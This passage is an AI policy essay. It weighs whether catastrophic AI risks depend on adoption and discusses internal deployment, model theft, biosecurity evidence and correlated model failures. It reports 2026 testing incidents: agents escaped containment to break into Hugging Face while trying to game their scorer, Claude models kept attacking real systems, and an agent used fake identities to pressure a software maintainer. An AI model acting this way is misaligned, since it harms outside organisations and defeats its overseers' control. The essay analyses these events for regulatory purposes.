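Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling products the government considers too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Since Thompson hadn't defined the word, they proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

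- It is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, without clear evidence that the harm will happen, and especially when a less restrictive remedy exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, for example by restricting an AI company in order to stop criminals.
- It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

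Narayanan and Kapoor treat these marks as matters of degree, and think an intervention with more of them needs a stronger justification. A statute requiring a licence before release would be precautionary and would burden companies for other people's crimes, but a legislature would at least have debated it. An emergency order imposing the same requirement would skip that debate and so have all three marks. Narayanan and Kapoor put voluntary testing before release low on the scale and consider US export controls on chips a modest step. They object most to a system in which officials decide which models anyone may publish.

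Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples are about governments that went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear nonproliferation has been more successful, but Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to enriched uranium, a scarce material with no equivalent in AI.

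The marks are useful for comparing proposals, but they don't separate resilience from nonproliferation as neatly as the essay suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more thoroughly. Screening guards against an attack that may never come, and it burdens firms that have done nothing wrong. It seems reasonable because it is cheap and leaves legitimate customers alone. So a rule's cost, and whether a less restrictive rule would work, probably matter more than whether it has the first two marks. The objection that a rule bypasses the legislature is different, and it applies even to a sensible rule.

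Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They want to repair the ordinary process of policymaking. A critic could reply that if the repair takes ten years, a restriction that delays a dangerous capability by a few months may be the best option available. The disagreement is partly about American government, so evidence about AI won't settle it.

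### Jobs and safety are separate arguments

Many readers accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not their view of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this coherent because they defend the two views with different arguments.

AI's effect on jobs depends on diffusion because, however capable a model is, employers still have to build products around it, change how people work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, including supervising AI. Thompson finds the record so far consistent with this. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment of radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace, was still rising.

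Some people who expect very rapid AI progress partly agree. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted economic growth of 3% to 5%, not the 20% to 30% that some enthusiasts forecast, because the physical world resists digital change. The LessWrong critic also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But the critic objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and can't be used to predict what will be left for people to do once AI and robots can perform nearly all work. The point about 2035 is more useful to a legislator deciding what to do this decade.

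The argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, which researchers call the offence-defence balance. Narayanan and Kapoor state in the May essay that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that defenders can win comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them more effectively, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier changes were painful. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to be at real risk from AI.

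The precedent is only partly reassuring. The older tools found flaws, but a skilled person usually had to turn them into working attacks and carry them out. In the AI Security Institute's tests, models completed whole simulated intrusions without human help. This removes a shortage of skilled attackers that had protected many badly defended organisations. Defenders get the same tools, but a school with no security staff can't make much use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly propose paying for the school's defence, but safety then depends on money that governments have mostly not yet spent.

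They similarly argue that an attacker making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points whether or not AI supplied the information. The LessWrong critic considers biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI only has to lower the skill needed to make a pathogen and doesn't have to act on its own. Whether that skill remains a serious obstacle depends on what happens in laboratories, and hardly at all on how quickly companies adopt AI.

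### Can institutions test AI before they trust it?

Narayanan and Kapoor also use adoption to argue against the fear that AI systems will act dangerously against their users' wishes. They argue that a system has to work well on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before giving it control of anything valuable.

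The argument works for systems that fail openly but is weaker for those that behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, wrote that signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems, roughly a system's apparent understanding of its own circumstances, reflect something complex that "we can neither fully explain or predict". Clark wasn't replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, but if a model can recognise a test, good results in a trial period are weaker evidence of what it will do later.

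Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on limits outside the model, such as financial controls and restricted access to data. The LessWrong critic doubts that the problem can be solved and thinks companies racing one another will tolerate errors. Neither side proves its case, but the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Those agents did damage without any hospital or bank having to adopt them, so the gradual trust-building that the argument describes had no chance to work.

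They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers didn't intend, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the question. The LessWrong critic thinks nuclear war is a better comparison, since the outcome depends on the future choices of many people. If research can settle the question soon, it makes sense to fund the research before restricting anyone, but otherwise a legislature that waits for an answer may wait indefinitely.

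### What would count against the argument?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety regulation would become harder if AI were adopted in consequential tasks so quickly that regulators couldn't step in until it was too late. In April 2025 they had seen no example of this, even where no regulation stood in the way, and they called the speed of adoption a key measure to track.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't state how fast adoption would be too fast, or exactly which tasks count as consequential, so people can disagree about whether the test has already failed. The LessWrong critic points to the US armed forces, which use AI widely, and to the Pentagon's request for unrestricted access to Anthropic's frontier model for all lawful purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because much of it is classified and follows different rules. That is a fair limit for an essay, but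 it leaves a large gap in any general claim that institutions have time to adapt, because military decisions are among the most consequential.

Software development is another possible counterexample. The LessWrong critic writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Both can be true, since programmers may use AI to write most of their code and still keep their jobs. But for the law, how fast the work changed may matter more than how many people still do it, especially if the software runs something important.

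The two sides also disagree about testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The LessWrong critic cites an estimate that AI forecasters will match the best human ones by mid-2027, and a study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, usually argued more persuasively than a human did. The persuasion study is weak evidence against their claim as worded, because people can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interests. Their argument would suffer more if the forecasting prediction failed, since they use it to support their wider view that people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone.

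Critics who expect AI to start improving itself think this would overcome all of these speed limits. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project expects this process to start in two to ten years and to make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system, though they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

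### Their position in late 2026

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with the researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

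Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide useful time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. In medicine, for instance, they accept that clinical trials will limit how fast AI produces cures, and want to know whether trials could safely become faster. They place themselves between two groups. Many AI company heads, and some of the industry's harshest critics, assume that a superintelligent system would overcome every practical obstacle. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to keep AI from disturbing them.

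Their case for letting law follow diffusion is in tension with their wish for governments to remove obstacles to useful adoption, because some of those obstacles give regulators time to learn. A reform that shortened drug testing from ten years to two would bring treatments sooner but leave less time to discover a flaw in the software that helped design them. The reform might still be worthwhile, but regulators would need to collect evidence about five times as fast.

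The new group also plans to study the frontier directly by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects and repeating the exercise as models improve, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. In the first trials, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences in which technical work on making models behave as intended is only one part. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, to become central.

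## Which catastrophic risks need no wide adoption?

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument works best for harms that appear only when organisations start to rely on AI. Some catastrophic risks can appear sooner, and a simple way to find them is to ask how many people must use a model before the harm can happen. Before it has any customers, a model can cause damage inside the company that built it, break out of a test, or be stolen. One person or a small group could misuse a model for a biological or cyber attack. Other risks require many users, because they build up as banks, hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI.

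The number of users a harm requires affects which laws can prevent it, though it does not indicate how likely the harm is. Rules on products or uses come too late if the harm happens before anyone sells or adopts the model.

### Internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how internal deployment differs from a public release. Staff sometimes use a version of the model that complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

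An employee could then misdirect the system, deliberately or through a careless instruction, or the system could cause damage that nobody asked for. If the damage affected the code or data behind the company's next model, customers might receive the fault months later in a product that had passed its own checks. A law that applied only from that product's release would take effect after the problem had begun in a different system.

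Outsiders would have little chance of noticing problems with a model used only inside the company that built it. When a product is on the market, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but internal use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must send the regulator their trial plans before testing begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that companies may largely lack formal procedures for deciding when to deploy a model internally.

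Recent frontier laws do address internal use, but unevenly. The table gives Kwon and Casper's reading of them as of January 2026.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Exempts systems made solely for scientific research; the developer decides which later changes are large enough to matter |
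| California's SB 53 | Yes, through quarterly risk summaries and incident reports within 15 days | Doesn't define "extensively", a key term for deciding which internal use counts; no independent check on the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, through similar summaries and incident reports within 72 hours | Leaves the same term undefined; no protection for whistleblowers |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Only in part, because enforcement begins when a company releases a system | Officials must already know which companies to investigate |

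The federal bill would have evaluators look for AI systems that scheme or escape human control. These dangers are most likely to arise where systems have wide permissions and few safeguards. Oddly, a company that kept such a system in-house would face no enforcement.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who makes the decisions. Companies could publish some of this and give the rest to regulators in confidence. Better reports would help, but a quarterly summary is slow for a system that engineers may change every day. A deadline for reporting incidents helps only once the company knows about them, and in July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to discover one.

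### The testing incidents of 2026

Developers test whether new models can attack computer systems to learn what safeguards a product will need. They often switch off existing safeguards to see everything the model can do. In July 2026 OpenAI gave many AI agents (copies of a model that each work on a task alone) a set of difficult hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

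OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the protections in the version now available to the public. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

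OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible exercises and had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their results.

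OpenAI could have acted sooner. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet against the rules in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

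OpenAI's later tests suggest that its products had protections its research lacked. Giving a model the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in the same exercises more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

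OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed the access. In the worst case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems.

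Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. It therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is a reasonable reading of much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered whether its target might be real and dismissed the possibility, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding from three uncontrolled cases that newer models behave better.

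The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then had a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in late July. The agents went beyond the legitimate exercise they had been given. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

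In all three cases, organisations were testing models, and no customer was using a product. Two of the organisations had built the models they tested, and the third was a government body with a good reputation for testing. Rules about how customers use AI would not have affected any of them.

### How much do the incidents prove?

None of the incidents came close to causing mass death or the collapse of a vital system. They show that AI agents can attack outsiders before anyone adopts them, but they give little idea of how often such attacks will happen or how bad they could get.

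Frequency is hard to judge because the test conditions varied so much. Anthropic found about one bad run in 23,500, whereas AISI found one in 12. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected effort by a single agent. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs. These figures come from a single hacking exercise, so they don't show which model is safer in general.

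METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI decided the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside reviewers affected some of their wording.

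The investigation didn't establish what in the models' training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks this would take, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI says that training had rewarded some earlier cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, but outsiders haven't been able to check this explanation. Forlini adds that OpenAI's technical report left out the exact instructions the agents received.

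Some of the fixes are ordinary, which is grounds for optimism. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models during all training and tests in which they can use tools, and it expects staff to pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

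### Theft of a model

A stolen model could also cause harm without any public release. A model's weights are a file, so a hacker or an employee with the right access could copy them. As with an open-weight model, the developer could then neither monitor nor recall the copy, and the thief could try to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Product rules would still bind the developer, but the developer would no longer control how the copy was used.

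The law would therefore have to apply from the moment a dangerous model exists, for example by setting security standards for the computers that store it. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, opposes most limits on frontier development but wants governments to pay for defences that include securing model weights. The evidence for this risk is weaker than for accidents in testing. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of a test, and no criminal stole a frontier model in any of the incidents. But the incidents show that a developer's internal network can be less secure than its staff suppose. OpenAI has tightened access to its weights since July.

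### Cyber attacks by one person or a small group

An attacker using AI to break into a network needs a capable model, a vulnerable target and enough time. Hacking is already illegal, but police usually act after the damage and may be unable to reach an attacker in another country. Until open-weight models catch up, rules that require developers to refuse requests for attacks and close suspicious accounts can stop some attackers before they do damage.

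A criminal could ask agents to do what they did unprompted in the testing incidents. Hundreds of agents divided the work of the Hugging Face attack among themselves, so one person might no longer need a skilled team. A frontier rule helps with this risk mainly because it can give defenders early warning.

### Biological weapons

Biological misuse could do more damage, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A chatbot's advice can only partly replace practice. Banning the use of AI to make biological weapons would add little, since making them is already a serious crime. Requiring developers to block dangerous answers would act early enough, but only for models they still control. Once an attacker has those answers, the attack can be prevented only by physical means, such as a supplier refusing an order.

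The best public evidence on how much AI helps comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to have access to either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models of the time with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus.

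Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for others.

This is evidence against claims that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a weapon-maker, but weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. With nine successes among 153 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled results across the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps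 that the researchers tracked.

The trial has two other limits as a guide for lawmakers. It tested novices working alone, so it didn't measure how much a model would help a trained biologist or an organised group. It also used models from the summer of 2025, and several newer generations have been released since. The researchers recommend repeating such trials as models and users improve. If governments want to base rules on evidence, regular repeats would probably be more useful than another written test of what models know.

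### Should governments test models before release?

The usual proposal for these risks is to require developers to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Markus Anderljung and his co-authors made an influential early case for regulating frontier models in 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites their work for the idea that different levels of risk may call for different kinds of release, such as gradual release or access only through the developer's servers. Hong and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among other works, for the concern that AI could spread dangerous laboratory skills. As a review, the report supports that concern more than any particular law.

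The companies' position has also changed. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay endorsing binding tests like those for new medicines, with government power to block unsafe releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, describe this as a reversal of Anthropic's long-standing position. They add that China already requires a security assessment before any public-facing AI service can launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. This suggests that an industry can still grow quickly when releases are reviewed first. However, Chinese officials also check for political content, and the number of filings doesn't show how well they examine dangerous abilities.

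Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, thinks that making safety tests a condition of release is unlikely to work, because the risks are too varied, people can use one model in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast. He also doubts that any country can control development worldwide, since an AI company that disliked its regulator could move abroad or publish its model. This second point is a strong objection to any plan to keep a capability from criminals permanently. It matters less for accidents, because a country can reduce the danger from laboratories on its territory whatever happens elsewhere.

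The 2026 incidents show a different weakness, since they all happened during the kind of testing that such a law would require. A licence required at release would have come after the Hugging Face attack, and it would never have applied to the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had no plans to sell it. Requiring more testing could even increase the danger if the tests were badly contained. AISI's experience shows that handing the testing to a government body doesn't remove this problem.

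A better rule would cover how companies train, test and use their models, with a check before release as one step. It would set standards for isolating and monitoring tests, require companies to quickly notify the victims of any escape, and give outside investigators enough access to find the cause. Koonin favours something similar. He wants developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a designated government body, instead of needing approval before release. He compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners stay in regular contact with a bank and can demand changes before a crisis. Such supervisors could see an internal model that a release test would miss.

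### Where downstream defences work

Narayanan and Kapoor would again reply that the best place to stop misuse is downstream of the model. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat controls on models. A hospital that had fixed its software would still be safer after such a breakthrough.

The reply is strongest for biological weapons, because making them still requires physical steps. Besides screening orders for synthetic DNA, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. The biology trial supports them, since a lack of practical skill remained a serious obstacle even for people with unrestricted models.

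But downstream defences may need to keep up with the frontier. Koonin warns that AI could help people design genetic sequences that existing screening databases don't recognise. Screening companies would then need to learn from developers or government tests what the newest models can do.

The testing incidents give the downstream argument mixed support. Some downstream defences worked. A volunteer rejected the malicious code, automatic checks took about an hour to remove the software that Anthropic's model had published, and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew of it. However, two of the three victims in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, and 15 systems ran the harmful software before the checks removed it. AISI concluded that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant, and it doesn't expect vigilance to reliably stop a more capable agent.

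The reply is weakest on events inside a developer. Better security at hospitals and banks would limit the damage from an escaped agent, but only the developer can stop the test, and only people with access to the developer can find out that something is going wrong. No outside defence would protect the company's next model from a fault introduced during training. Since Narayanan and Kapoor already favour transparency duties, they could support much of the supervision described above. The remaining disagreement is whether officials should also have the power to halt a test or a training run before anyone outside the company is harmed.

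## Which catastrophic risks grow with adoption?

Some catastrophic risks build up as society comes to depend on AI, and the models involved may be years old. People often associate catastrophic risk with the frontier and everyday harm with diffusion. That doesn't fit these risks, though it does fit a stolen model or an agent that breaks out of a test.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the decisive route, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, smaller harms from many AI systems interact over years and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The smaller harms include manipulation, surveillance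 and lost jobs, most of which count as everyday harms when they happen to one person at a time.

Whether adoption could plausibly lead to catastrophe depends on what organisations adopt, what builds up as they adopt it, and what triggers the catastrophe.

### Many firms, one model

In the simplest case, many organisations adopt the same model, or different products built on it. As more do so, more could fail together because of a hidden flaw, a faulty update or an outage.

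Suppose that 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure this year, and that when a system fails, every firm using it fails too. On average one firm will fail, however many systems there are. But the chance that most of the firms fail in the same year does depend on the number of systems, and if all 100 use the same one, that chance is 1%.

| | 100 separate systems | Two systems, 50 firms each | One shared system |
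|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 37% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 10 firms fail | Less than 1 in 10 million | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

If 100 firms use separate AI systems, each with an unrelated 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is practically zero. Sharing one such system raises that chance to 1%. The shared system also looks safer in most years, because 99 years in 100 pass without any failure. A regulator who examined the firms one by one would find the same 1% risk at each, whether or not they shared a system.

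Customers of a failed bank can go to another one, unless all the banks fail on the same day. The harm from 100 failures at once can therefore be far more than 100 times the harm from one.

Sharing a system can still be the right choice, because a large supplier may be more reliable than anything a small firm could build. If 100 firms replaced separate systems that each failed 1% of the time with a shared one that failed 0.1% of the time, the average number of failures would fall by 90%, but there would still be a one-in-a-thousand chance of all 100 firms failing at once. Each firm would sensibly choose the more reliable system, but nobody would be responsible for deciding whether society could cope with losing all of them.

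### Do different models fail separately?

Firms could avoid this problem by buying models from different companies, if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests models may become more alike as they improve.

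The pattern is similar in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overlapping training data is one likely cause. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which would distort the result.

Copies of a single model add even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. By the standard formula, n agents are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) independent forecasters, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4. In a simulated market, ten agents got 67.6% of questions right, while one agent alone got 70.2%. The gap is within the margin of error, but the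 other nine agents brought no visible benefit.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that all such findings depend on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Suppose two models take a test. Both always get the easy half right, and on the hard half each is right half the time, independently of the other. Each model scores 75%. A calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 62.5% of questions, but they will actually match on 75%. The excess agreement arises because some questions are easier than others.

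Kim and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so unrelated models might still choose the same one. This affects the remedy more than the danger. If every bank's model misjudges the same loans, the banks will lose money together whatever the reason, but changing supplier won't help if the models err because the loans are hard to judge. The people whom the models replace may also misjudge the same difficult cases, so it is useful to compare the models with them. Kim and colleagues cite one such comparison, by Wenger and Kenett, in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Nobody seems to have made an equally clear comparison for lending or medical decisions.

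Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Random choice is too low a baseline, since good recruiters should often agree that someone is unsuitable. Still, the result shows that firms using many different models can all reject the same people. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), equally accurate models can disagree about individuals on many tasks, but ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

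### Infrastructure without a fallback

A payment network, power company or hospital might adopt AI to run its daily operations. Over the years, it would lose the ability to work without AI as experienced staff retired and engineers switched off the old software. An outage or cyberattack that once disrupted service for an afternoon could then stop it for weeks. This risk doesn't require many organisations to share a model, because a single organisation may be enough if it runs a national grid.

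The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes the weaknesses in terms of criticality (roughly, how much damage the loss of a supplier would do), concentration (how few suppliers there are) and substitutability (how easily a firm could replace one). Its report, as quoted in Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up*, found that generative AI relies on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. Two banks with different models may therefore depend on the same data centres. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), Milliken and Seers reported that the Bank had drawn a similar lesson from recent outages at Microsoft and Google.

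In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Sarah Breeden (2026) told central bankers to treat disruption at many firms at once as more likely than before. She asked whether key firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be ready to take over one another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks planned to do in 2022. She also noted that repairs can cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. This complicates the advice to fix flaws within hours, because if every hospital installs a fix the same morning, any mistake in it will reach them all at once.

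Operators of critical systems are cautious, which is one reason for doubt. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reports little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance or trading. The firms thought the gains did not justify relying on such unpredictable systems. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences.

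But the committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, expected the risk to grow, possibly fast, as better technology changed firms' calculations. It also warned that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may not count the costs to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements. A firm's caution therefore protects others much less than it protects the firm. The evidence on power and health systems is thinner. Kasirzadeh cites how one power station's failure can spread through a grid, but that happens without AI.

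### Trading and lending models that move in step

The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial stability in focus* paper on AI warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead lenders to underestimate the same risks. Bad loans would then build up unnoticed across many banks until a recession exposed them.

If many funds use similar AI models, they may come to hold similar investments. Bad news then prompts them all to sell, and the falling price quickly prompts more selling.

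This happened without AI in early 2026. After war broke out in the Middle East, some hedge funds unwound positions they held in common, and the sector's net borrowing against British government bonds fell by £19 billion, or 21%. The Bank's committee found that hedge funds' selling had amplified the rise in yields. Markets absorbed the shock, which is some evidence that ordinary safeguards work, though it was a single episode.

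Experiments suggest that AI traders may be less prone to panic and imitation than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models relied more on an asset's underlying value and didn't reproduce the large price bubbles that human traders create. But models that don't imitate other traders can still buy or sell together if they all interpret the same news in the same way. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with simpler agents that learn by trial and error on financial coordination problems, and concluded that the type of AI strongly affects stability, so results from one type may not apply to another.

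The Bank's committee is worried about this kind of similarity. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it examined in November how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information. The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden suggested considering "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a crash. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

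### Large populations of agents

AI agents may increasingly deal with one another. A shopper's agent could bargain with a shop's agent, which could order from a supplier's. As people and firms adopt more agents, the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. Nobody can test all of these interactions in advance, and an error that one agent passes to the next could start a failure that no single developer would have found.

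*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents with opposing goals harm one another or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when society wants them to compete. The survey lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and weak security between agents.

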